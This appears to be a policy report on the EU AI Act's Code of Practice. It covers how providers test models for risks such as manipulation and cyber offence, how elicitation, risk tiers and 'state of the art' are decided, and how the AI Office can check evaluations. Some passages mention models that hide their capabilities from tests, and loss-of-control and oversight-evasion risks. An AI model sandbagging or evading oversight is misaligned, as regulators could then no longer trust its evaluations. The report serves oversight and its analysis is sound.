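Harmful manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks, so the company has to evaluate the model for it. It starts with a scenario in which a political group uses thousands of fake accounts to hold personal conversations with voters before an election. It could instead have chosen one in which a fraudster deceives a finance minister. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, but contains no scenarios itself.

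For its test, the company recruits volunteers and asks them to rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of them then discuss the policy with the model for ten minutes, and the other half discuss it with a trained human campaigner for the same time. Everyone then rates their agreement again. The human campaigners shift opinions by 4.0 points on average and the model by 5.0, so the model is 5.0 ÷ 4.0 = 1.25 times as persuasive.

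A study needs enough volunteers to distinguish an average opinion change of 5.0 points from one of 4.0. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, 500 people in each group are too few to do this reliably. The company would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The Code does not set a minimum number of participants, but its requirement of internal validity would count against the smaller study.

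For elicitation, the company then removes the model's safeguards and fine-tunes the model on transcripts of successful persuasion, because the political group in its scenario has the money and technical staff to do the same. This version shifts opinions by 5.8 points, 1.45 times as much as the human campaigners do.

The company's framework defines a risk tier that begins when a model is 1.5 times as persuasive as a trained human. The company applies a 10% safety margin, so it treats any result above 1.35 as reaching the tier. The ordinary version would have passed, but the fine-tuned version does not, so the company must add the safeguards its framework lists for that tier and assess the model again. A rival whose tier begins at 2.0 could release an identical model without those safeguards.

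| Choice | Who decides | Limits in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to evaluate for manipulation | Fixed by the Code | It is a specified risk, so every signatory must |
| Scenario | Left to the provider | It must be appropriate and concern the specified risk |
| Test | Bounded by the Code | State-of-the-art, rigorous and suited to the risk, with some open-ended testing |
| Elicitation effort | Bounded by the Code | At least equal to that of the misusers in the scenario, and to expected use |
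| Pass mark | Left to the provider | Measurable, defined by capabilities, with a safety margin |
| Evaluator | Bounded by the Code | Internal team plus a qualified, independent outsider, unless an exception applies |
| What to report to the AI Office | Mostly fixed by the Code | All relevant results, the methods and at least five random samples per test |

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

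The provider defines the tiers in its framework. For each of the four specified risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that there is always a further tier to serve as a warning. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The provider must then explain how it uses the tiers and why this keeps the risks acceptable. The safety margin has to allow for tests that underestimate the model, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. The Code does not set the size of the margin, and it allows providers to express risks in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

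A tier based on capabilities describes what a model can do, such as "The model can guide a beginner through most steps of making a pathogen", but does not state how much harm, with what probability, society should tolerate, as a limit on risk would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk limits, which are normal in aviation and nuclear power. The Code permits such limits but does not require them, so signatories can largely keep their existing approach.

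Competition makes it harder to hold to a fixed level of acceptable risk. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a company may want to proceed because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The reasoning is that one more such model adds little danger when a similar one is already available. But if every company reasons like this, the least careful one sets the standard for all. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Code does not mention marginal-risk clauses.

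As an internal check, the Code encourages companies to give responsibility for monitoring risk to a senior manager who does not also run research or product development, though that manager still works for a company that earns money when it releases the model.

### How much do public benchmarks cover?

A provider might hope to save money by using existing public benchmarks for most of its testing. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. It checked 194,955 questions from six benchmarks against a list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities drawn from the Code. The final Code has 14 and 10, so the paper's list omits or merges a few.

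Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Three AI models then labelled the same sample, and the researchers chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the experts most, to label everything else. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

More than half of all the questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to state false things as fact. Not one tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the capabilities and propensities under the Code's four specified risks:

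| Specified risk | Questions | Share of all questions | What the questions mostly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination and bias; 642 test manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | Harmful tendencies and lawlessness; 17 test knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness; 31 test hacking ability |
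| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment, mainly through exam questions on ethics |

The 88.2% figure for harmful manipulation is very misleading because it includes questions such as whether a model gets a historical fact right, which are almost no help in judging whether it could change a voter's mind. If we count only the 642 questions on manipulation, persuasion and deception, coverage is about 0.3%, which would make manipulation as neglected as the other three risks.

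The study makes the gap look wider than it is, because some of the zeros reflect the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks such as SWE-Bench, although OpenAI has used that one to assess whether its models could speed up AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, which their own survey lists as used by OpenAI and Anthropic.

The totals are also doubtful. The count of 115,700 questions for MMLU, a general knowledge test, appears to include almost 100,000 auxiliary training questions that are not part of the test whose results companies report. The AI model implausibly labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully.

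The main finding holds despite these problems. The general benchmarks that companies most often cite cannot show that a model meets the Code, though Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also run unpublished specialised tests. Providers have to build or commission most of the tests they need, which gives them more freedom than the wording of Appendix 3 suggests. Their results for a risk that has no common test cannot be checked against a common result.

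### What companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation, each for one model, with the Code's requirements. Anthropic described its methods for Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI for GPT-5 and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned".

The three companies that reported their methods did so in different ways. Anthropic gave its models tools and extra time to reason, and used helpful-only versions in its tests on biological and similar weapons. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges, and wrote that it used custom training and scaffolding where relevant, but did not say in which tests. Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. For machine-learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours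 in total for each set.

A model that gets 50 attempts will usually seem more capable than one that gets 12, so someone comparing the companies' headline results could easily mistake a difference in testing effort for a difference between models. None of the entries specifically mentions elicitation in tests for manipulation.

The comparison covers only public documents, so a blank entry does not prove that a company did no elicitation. Of the five companies with blank entries, only xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter, and its model, Grok-4, came out just before the Code was published. All eight models date from 2025, so practices may also have changed since then.

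Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied the promises that companies make before they test anything. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for them. They gave low scores, but accept that this may be natural in such a young field, because the criteria draw on industries with decades of experience. The more serious problem is that the frameworks were often too vague for readers to predict what a company would do in a given situation, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

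For biological risks, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds that the rules leave providers "considerable discretion". It points out that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office will struggle to compare their results. Evaluations have also focused on the standard public version of a model, and less on the versions with fewer restrictions that companies give selected customers, such as biologists, through trusted access programmes. The most dangerous version in use may therefore be the one tested least consistently.

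Signatories must show the AI Office more than they show the public, including their unredacted frameworks and Model Reports with almost no redactions. They also publicise their own efforts. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. As of early December 2026, no independent study appears to have compared signatories' full Model Reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Code has improved testing.

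### Should providers have this much freedom?

The best case for it comes from Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, an article in the journal *Science*. Nine of its 22 authors worked at the AI Office, although they wrote in a personal capacity. They start from proportionality, a principle of EU law that binds the Commission when it requires something of a company. Applied to an evaluation, it has three parts:

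- The evaluation must be suitable, meaning that it tells the regulator enough about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the risk, and rigorous.
- It must be necessary, meaning that no other test is at least as informative and less of a burden.
- It must be balanced, meaning that the burden does not clearly outweigh what the regulator learns.

They apply this to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the code containing planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to the work of professional security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and is the most realistic, but appears to cost the most. Each test offers a level of information that the other two cannot provide as cheaply, so none is redundant.

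Mougan and colleagues therefore suggest testing in stages. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to find one alone. The regulator would require the harder tests only if the model did well or there were other signs of danger. The Code's lighter tests between full assessments follow the same idea.

A fixed list of tests would fit badly with this approach. It would impose the same costs on a small company with a modest model as on OpenAI, and it would soon be out of date, as the general benchmarks proposed for classifying models already are. It would also encourage companies to train their models for the listed tests.

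In staged testing, a cheap test can rule out a danger only if the testers drew out the model's full abilities, so a provider that puts little effort into elicitation could stop at the first stage with a reassuring result. The most advanced models of late 2026 are also likely to do well enough on simple screening tests that they need the expensive ones anyway.

Mougan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for measuring how informative an evaluation is or weighing that against its burden. Science can narrow the choice, but someone still has to make a value judgment, and under the Code the provider makes it first.

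Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are especially hard to test. A provider has much to gain from an early release, and it can help bring one about by picking a mild scenario, an easy test or a high tier, each of which may look reasonable on its own.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. That is too strong a claim about the Code's signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria and their decision to release a model, and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. It is more accurate about disclosure to the public, which sees a summary at most. Lena proposes a public taxonomy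 of such choices, which would make them visible without prescribing what companies should choose.

Proportionality and fast-moving science are much better reasons to let providers choose their test methods than to let them decide what counts as a pass. A provider's engineers may well know better than any official how to test a model for persuasion, but they have no special knowledge of how much election interference Europeans should tolerate. A risk tier can also stay the same while the tests for it improve. The drafters could have set minimum tiers for the four specified risks and left the choice of tests to providers, although some of the companies that signed might then have refused.

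## Who settles what "state of the art" means?

Nobody has yet settled which evaluation methods count as "state of the art". A provider chooses its methods and must be able to justify them, the AI Office can disagree, and the EU's courts ultimately decide what the law means. The Code of Practice defines the term but does not name methods that meet the definition, and as of early December 2026, neither the AI Office nor the Scientific Panel appears to have published a list of them.

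The vagueness is partly deliberate. Soder and Prović write that when a technology moves fast, specific rules can be obsolete before they apply, while vague rules leave companies unsure how to comply. "State of the art" is a dynamic reference, meaning that its content changes with the field while the legal text stays the same. This keeps the rule from going out of date, but somebody has to keep working out what it requires.

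### The definition in the Code

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves as the best at a given time. Providers can therefore settle what counts as best practice by agreeing with each other, but not what counts as state of the art.

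The definition makes more sense if it means that companies' agreement on a method is not enough to make it state of the art, but does not disqualify it either. Under a strict reading, if every leading company adopted the best known method, it would become best practice and stop being state of the art, even though there would be nothing better to use.

A recital in the Code says that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, but it allows a less advanced method if that method can show conclusively that there is no systemic risk. For example, a basic chemistry test may be enough to show that a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent if the model fails it even after testers have fine-tuned it on chemistry. Measure 3.2, which contains the duty to evaluate, has no such exception, so it is unclear whether a provider could rely on the recital.

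In another recital, the signatories agree that if a provider achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, this should count as advancing the state of the art.

The definition comes from the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act uses the phrase without defining it, and requires "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect it. "Standardised" suggests methods that many people already use, while "forefront", the word in the Code's definition, could include a method published last month. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that Article 55 requires only the best methods in common use. The Code's glossary would not refute that argument, because a voluntary code cannot change what the Act means.

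### A test case

In this invented example, two companies each test a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They use different methods of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. An academic team then publishes a paper that compares both methods with a third, using a model that anyone can download.

| Elicitation method | Who uses it | Hacking tasks solved, out of 100 | Cost of a full test |
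|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on similar tasks | Company A | 28 | €40,000 |
| Tools and 50 attempts at each task | Company B | 33 | €90,000 |
| Fine-tuning, plus software that lets the model check and correct its work | The academic team | 46 | €70,000 |

Both companies got results for their own models close to those in the paper. Both have promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 40 tasks or more, a figure that already includes a safety margin. Both can release their models without those safeguards if they use their own methods, but perhaps neither could if they used the academic team's method.

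The state of the art is easier to identify in elicitation than in most areas, because elicitation methods can be ranked fairly objectively. A model may fail a test only because it was tested poorly, so a higher score is usually closer to what the model can do, provided the testers did not train it on the answers. There is no equally simple way to rank two experiments on political persuasion.

Even here, the ranking depends on how testers count refusals. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. But if the academic team had counted refusals this way and the companies had not, the team could have reported a higher score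 without drawing any more ability out of the model.

### What leading companies do

Leading companies have a good claim to set the standard. They have the models, the computing power and many of the people who have tested systems this advanced. A method that one of them already uses is feasible, and a rule based on common practice would treat competitors alike.

On this view, both companies in the test case comply. The paper would matter only once the industry adopted its method, and neither company has much reason to adopt it early, because better elicitation would make its own model look more dangerous. If every company waits for the others, the standard won't change. Companies also have no single practice to copy. The number of attempts they allow a model, for instance, has varied widely between companies.

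Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, provide the best evidence of how much the companies have in common. They searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

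This helps answer the complaint that the drafters had invented impractical demands. If five companies describe doing something, a sixth can hardly call it impossible, although it may still say it is too expensive for a company of its size.

The comparison doesn't show that the companies were already meeting the Code. A relevant passage may cover only part of a measure, and a published commitment doesn't prove that the company kept it. Stelling and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't indicate legal compliance. Soder and Prović point out that the Code's requirement for a safety framework resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had written earlier, so some overlap was to be expected.

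A method also isn't state of the art just because five companies have used it. Under the Code's glossary, a method that leading providers share is more likely to be best practice, which state of the art is supposed to exceed. If five companies let their models try each hacking task 50 times, that would show the method is practical, but not that it brings out as much ability as the academic team's.

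### What the wider expert community can show

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that the standard should depend on evidence that independent experts can check, not on what providers accept. Their memo, which has 17 authors, is a joint work of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford and The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. Experts on AI and other high-risk fields discussed an early version at a workshop in October 2025.

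The memo calls state of the art a "process-driven concept", meaning that a method earns the label through scientific scrutiny, whoever invented it. The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) gives peer review, independent reproduction and the structured collection of expert judgments as examples of such scrutiny. A university or a campaign group could therefore advance the state of the art, just as a company could.

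Eder and colleagues propose three criteria, which they base on precedents in EU law:

- Availability means that providers can technically adopt the method now. It need not be fully public, because publishing some methods would create security risks or make them less effective.
- Proportionality means that the method strikes the best possible balance between effectiveness and burden. If a risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle can justify a more demanding method even at greater cost.
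- Verifiability means that independent experts can scrutinise the claims made for the method. Its developers must document it clearly, and other people must be able to reproduce any test results.

In the test case, the academic team's method is probably available, because both companies already know how to fine-tune a model and run software around it. The team would have to show that the method also works on models other than the one in its paper. The method would be verifiable only if another group repeated the experiment and got similar results.

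Company B's method is clearly less proportionate than the academic team's, because it costs €20,000 more and brings out less ability. Company A's method is still the cheapest and might do for a first check. If it had produced a score of 2 out of 100, Company A could perhaps have stopped there. But a score of 28 is too close to 40 to rule out the risk, so Company A would have to move on to the stronger method.

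Real evaluations will rarely be simple to compare. Mougan and colleagues point out that one evaluation can be more informative than another about one part of a risk and less informative about a different part. The burden of an evaluation also has several parts, including the cost of developing the test, the cost of running it and how far it intrudes on the company's business.

An expert community also has no obvious way to announce a verdict. Researchers disagree, and a paper may look convincing for six months until somebody fails to reproduce it. Eder and colleagues therefore propose a process with three steps:

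1. Monitoring: experts look for gaps in current methods, for example when a new kind of risk appears.
2. Innovation and evidence sharing: anybody, including providers, academics and civil society groups, can develop a method to fill a gap and send the evidence to the AI Office, and to other experts where appropriate.
3. Assessment and communication: the AI Office, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, decides whether the method meets the three criteria and announces the new state of the art.

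The memo also recommends that the AI Office keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. A company could then look up the methods it has to match. Without an announced date, Company A cannot tell whether it has to change its testing when the paper appears, after a second team has confirmed the result, or only for its next model.

The last step gives the decision to the AI Office, so under this proposal experts would supply the evidence and a regulator would judge it. That is sensible, but if a register became a checklist, companies might stop looking for better methods. A company that invented a stronger test might also keep quiet about it, because the AI Office could then expect the company to use that test on every new model. Credit for advancing the state of the art is a fairly weak incentive to disclose it.

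### What the AI Office can decide

The AI Office can act without waiting for a new process, because enforcing Article 55 already requires it to judge whether a provider's methods are good enough. It also has information that nobody else has, since it receives Model Reports from both Company A and Company B, while academics can read only what the companies publish. Even so, it may find the reports as hard to compare as the biological evaluations that GovAI studied.

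The signatories have also accepted some AI Office guidance in advance, because a recital in the Code says that the Safety and Security chapter must be interpreted "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". If the Office issued guidance that elicitation for cyber risks should normally include fine-tuning, a signatory could not easily argue that the Code means something else. The guidance would have less force against a company that has not signed, but the company would still know what the Office was likely to ask for.

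In the test case, the AI Office could ask both companies why they consider their methods state of the art. The companies should have an answer ready, because the Code requires signatories to record their reasons for relying on a particular method and to provide those reasons on request. The Office could then accept the reasons or tell the companies to match the academic team's results.

The Office might not need to decide what is state of the art. The Code separately requires testers to match the elicitation skills of the people who would misuse the model in the company's own scenario. Once the academic team has published its method, skilled criminals can read about it too, so a company whose scenario involves such criminals would have to test at that level anyway.

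A company that finished its tests before the paper came out has a good defence, because the method was not yet available. But the Code requires signatories to keep their safety frameworks at least state of the art. They must reassess a framework at least every 12 months while a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to believe the framework is no longer adequate. A credible paper showing that a company's tests miss more than a third of what a model can do would arguably be such a reason.

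The main argument against leaving the decision to the AI Office is that it may not keep up with the field. In their statement on the final Code, the chairs of the safety chapter praised the Office's staff but warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record in advanced AI. If the Office learned about a new method a year late, it would hold companies to last year's standard, even with strong legal powers.

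### What a court could settle

Only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation of Article 55. They do not have to follow the Code's glossary or the AI Office's guidance, and no court appears to have ruled on "state of the art" yet. Christoph Winter, general editor of the new scholarly Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, says that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary sets out the best arguments on each side of such questions, beginning with the chapter that contains Article 55.

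A court could decide whether a company must go beyond common industry practice, and how soon it must react to new research. It is much less likely to choose between three elicitation methods. As Mougan and colleagues note, the Court of Justice has long given the Commission some discretion in complex technical matters. They cite a 1991 judgment about an electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich had imported from Japan. The university wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European manufacturer made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The Commission had decided that European manufacturers did make one.

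The Court accepted that the Commission needed room for judgment on such a question, but struck down the decision because the Commission had consulted experts who lacked the right scientific background, had given the university no chance to put its case, and had not explained its reasons properly. Judges could approach a dispute over whether Company A's method is equivalent to the academic team's in the same way. They would probably not rank the methods themselves, but they would check whether the Commission had asked competent people and listened to the company.

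### What exists by December 2026

Much of the process that Eder and colleagues proposed does not seem to exist yet. The Future Society lists five priorities for the AI Office, and the public record shows uneven progress on them.

| Recommendation | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidance on how to assess the state of the art | None apparent, though there is material on related subjects |
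| Secure channels for submitting and sharing evidence | Providers report to the AI Office; no channel open to everybody is apparent |
| Formal role for the Scientific Panel in disputed cases | The Panel exists and is planning its work on evaluations, but does not seem to have issued an opinion |
| Regular use of expert networks | Partly in place, through workshops and the AI Office's Network of Evaluators |
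| Public register of state-of-the-art measures | None apparent |

The Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies that have signed the Code, seems to be the busiest channel. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* explains that members can comment on guidance documents and that the Office updates them on what it expects. The Taskforce must meet at least once a year, but it had met four times by 17 July 2026.

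That fourth meeting shows how the Office can shape the meaning of the Code without issuing a formal text. Besides warning about marginal-risk clauses, the Office presented ways for companies to analyse how people use a model after release and compare this with earlier test results, according to CADE. The Code already requires companies to monitor their models after release and lists several ways to do so. By giving a presentation on one of them, the Office strongly hinted at what it would like to see.

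A company that attends Taskforce meetings can ask questions, but outsiders have to rely on summaries. The AI Office publishes the list of members and has promised to register meetings and release high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. The Taskforce may seek views from third parties, but they have no right to take part. If Company A and Company B explained their elicitation methods at a meeting, the academic team might never find out why the companies had not adopted the team's own. The Future Society makes a similar argument for a register, which would inform outside experts as well as providers.

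Interpretive reports are more open. On 28 October 2026, the Commission's digital directorate published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8 of the Code, which concerns who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report covers how the commitment should be interpreted and what providers should do first, based on the commitment's wording, context and purpose and on practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist.

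The report on Commitment 8 says little about how to test a model, but its approach would suit evaluations well. A similar report on elicitation could explain which techniques a company should try for each risk and when it may leave one out. Such a report would not be binding, and it is unclear whether it would count as "AI Office guidance" under the Code's recital, since the one on Commitment 8 reads more like legal research than an official instruction.

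The closest thing for evaluations is the AI Office's workshop report on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators, which is more about who does the testing than how they do it. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office also asks experts for their views on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. These workshops give outside specialists a say before the Office decides, but the Office chooses whom to invite and what to ask.

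The Scientific Panel could carry more weight because it is independent. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026. At their second regular meeting, on 23 November, they discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations and on the Code's four specified risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had already contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. Either company would find it hard to dismiss an opinion from the Panel on the academic team's method.

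Changing the Code is the slowest way to update the standard. The AI Office is due to review it every two years, and the first review should take place by about the middle of 2027. The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended regular reviews that would take less work than the original drafting, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They also wanted the Office to publish guidance on new developments between reviews. Without it, a company could be working from a text several model generations out of date.

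### How environmental law sets a technical standard

EU law on industrial pollution has a much more developed solution to a similar problem. Large factories need a permit that reflects the "best available techniques" for limiting pollution. *Best Available Techniques (BAT)* gives the legal definition, which starts with the "most effective and advanced stage" in the development of an industrial activity. A technique is "available" only if the industry could use it on a realistic scale under economically and technically viable conditions.

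The Commission decides what this means for each industry, rather than leaving it to individual factories. The law requires it to organise an exchange of information with member states, the industries concerned and environmental groups (European Commission, 2012). A permanent office at the Joint Research Centre in Seville runs the technical work for each industry and drafts a reference document. The Commission then adopts the document's main conclusions as a binding decision, under the control of a committee of member states.

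*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/2009* (2020), a typical example, contains the conclusions for factories that treat surfaces with organic solvents, including those that preserve wood. National authorities must use such conclusions when they set permit conditions, and they normally have four years to update existing permits to match.

A similar system for AI would remove most of the uncertainty in the test case. Companies, researchers, member states and campaign groups would submit evidence on the three elicitation methods, and a technical office would compare the methods. The Commission would then adopt a conclusion that bound everyone, whether or not they had signed the Code. Environmental groups are guaranteed a place in the existing system, whereas civil society has no guaranteed place in the Signatory Taskforce.

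However, it would probably be far too slow. A reference document often takes several years to write or revise. That is tolerable for paint shops and sawmills, whose technology changes gradually, but by the time the Commission adopted a conclusion on elicitation, the models it was based on would be obsolete. The danger of an AI model is also harder to measure than pollution, because there is no agreed unit for loss of control as there is for solvent emissions.

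The Commission also currently lacks the legal power to copy this system in full. It could adopt binding common rules for providers only if it first found the Code inadequate. But it could already set up a similar standing exchange of evidence, with a fixed place for groups other than industry and a public document at the end. Nothing in the Act prevents this, and the document could serve as guidance until the legislators decided to give it more force.

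### Three levels in German law

German law offers a useful way to think about how demanding "state of the art" should be, because it separates three levels of technical standard. The Federal Constitutional Court explained them in 1978, in a case about a planned nuclear reactor at Kalkar:

- The "generally accepted rules of technology" are what most practitioners in a field agree on. They are easy for an authority to establish, but they tend to lag behind new developments.
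- The "state of the art" (*Stand der Technik*) is the front of technical development. A method can belong to it before most practitioners have accepted it, so authorities have to enter into the experts' disagreements.
- The "state of science and technology" (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*) is what the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. It applies to nuclear power. If engineers cannot yet build the protection that science calls for, the authority must refuse the licence.

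The Code's best practice is close to the generally accepted rules, and both companies in the test case would meet that standard if their methods were common in the industry. Under *Stand der Technik*, they would have to take the academic team's method seriously as soon as there was good evidence that it worked in practice. Under the nuclear standard, they would have to use the best method that science had shown to be necessary, and could not release their models without it.

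The German version of Article 55 uses the middle term, *Stand der Technik*. This does not settle what the article means, because EU courts interpret EU law independently of national concepts and give every language version equal weight. But the term fits the Code's definition well, since both go beyond what the industry has accepted. It also fits the availability criterion of Eder and colleagues, which excludes methods that nobody can use yet.

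The difference between the middle and the highest level matters most for loss of control, where even the best current tests may miss a model that hides what it can do. Under the nuclear standard, a company without an adequate test would have to wait until somebody developed one. The Code allows the company to use the best existing test, add a safety margin for what the test might have missed, and release the model if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

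## How can the AI Office check or overrule a provider's evaluation?

The AI Office can demand a provider's test records, test the model itself and require safeguards. In serious cases it can fine the provider or take the model off the EU market. To overrule a provider's evaluation, it has to issue a formal decision, not just declare that its own test result replaces the provider's. It must give reasons for the decision and defend them in court if the provider sues. As of early December 2026, the Office has sent formal requests for information, but there is no sign that it has evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered a measure or imposed a fine.

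### From a question to a court case

No dispute over a provider's evaluation has gone from start to finish, but the invented case of Company A shows how one might. After fine-tuning, the company's model solved 28 of 100 hacking tasks, fewer than the 40 at which the company has promised extra safeguards, so the company released it without them. The academic team has since published its method, and the AI Office suspects that this method would have brought out more of the model's ability.

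| Step | What the Commission must show | Whose test counts |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | The provider's |
| Commission evaluation (Article 92) | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks at EU level | The Commission's, or its appointed experts' |
| Measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for new safeguards, its own evaluation must also raise serious concern | The Commission's for new safeguards; not specified for withdrawal |
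| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke a rule or failed to cooperate, intentionally or negligently | Either |
| Court review | Its decision was lawful and well reasoned | Judges review the Commission's reasoning and are unlikely to choose a test |

The Commission can skip steps. If Company A's records proved that its evaluation fell short of Article 55, the Commission could fine the company without testing the model.

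### Asking for the records

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

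The Office could ask Company A for its test logs, fine-tuning data and reasons for not using the academic team's method. It could also ask the company to repeat the test with that method. But Article 91 covers documents and information, so Company A could object that it does not have to produce new results on request.

If the Scientific Panel needs information for its own work, it can ask the Commission to request it from the provider. At least a third of the panel's members must support asking, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and the Commission can still decline.

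### Two grounds for testing the model

Under Article 92(1)(a), the AI Office can test a model to check compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, so it has to request information first. A provider might hand over complete records of a weak test and argue that the Office now has enough information to judge the method. The Office could reply that the records don't show what the model can do, so it can't tell whether the weakness mattered. The Office has the better argument, because otherwise a provider could block an evaluation by thoroughly documenting a bad test.

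The AI Office can investigate systemic risks under Article 92(1)(b) without first requesting information or receiving a qualified alert. The investigation concerns the danger the model poses rather than its provider's conduct.

A test run on one ground may prove little on the other. If the Office used the academic team's method and Company A's model solved 45 tasks, the Office would have good reason to demand safeguards. But the result wouldn't prove that the company broke Article 55, because the method may not have existed when the company ran its tests. If the model solved only 30 tasks, the Office would have less reason to worry about the model, but the company's evaluation could still have been inadequate.

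The Office chooses the test after consulting the AI Board. The Act does not list methods for the Commission's evaluations, and Article 92 does not require them to reflect the state of the art, although a provider's evaluations must. In practice, the Commission would need a method at least as good as the provider's, since a provider could easily challenge a decision based on a worse one.

### Getting inside the model

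The Commission's implementing regulation of 20 July 2026 sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, eight days after the Commission's powers began to apply.

The Act mentions access to a model through programming interfaces and source code. The European Commission's regulation adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have. It must specify the access it wants in a formal decision with a deadline, and that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims.

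These details can change the result of a test. The academic team's method involves fine-tuning, which an ordinary interface may not allow. Speed also matters, because 50 attempts at each of 100 tasks would take about 35 days if each attempt took ten minutes and they ran one after another. The Commission can therefore set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the provider may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

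The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. Otherwise the provider could see which tasks the Commission used and train its next model on them.

### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. It can select them through an open call or from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or hire them through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

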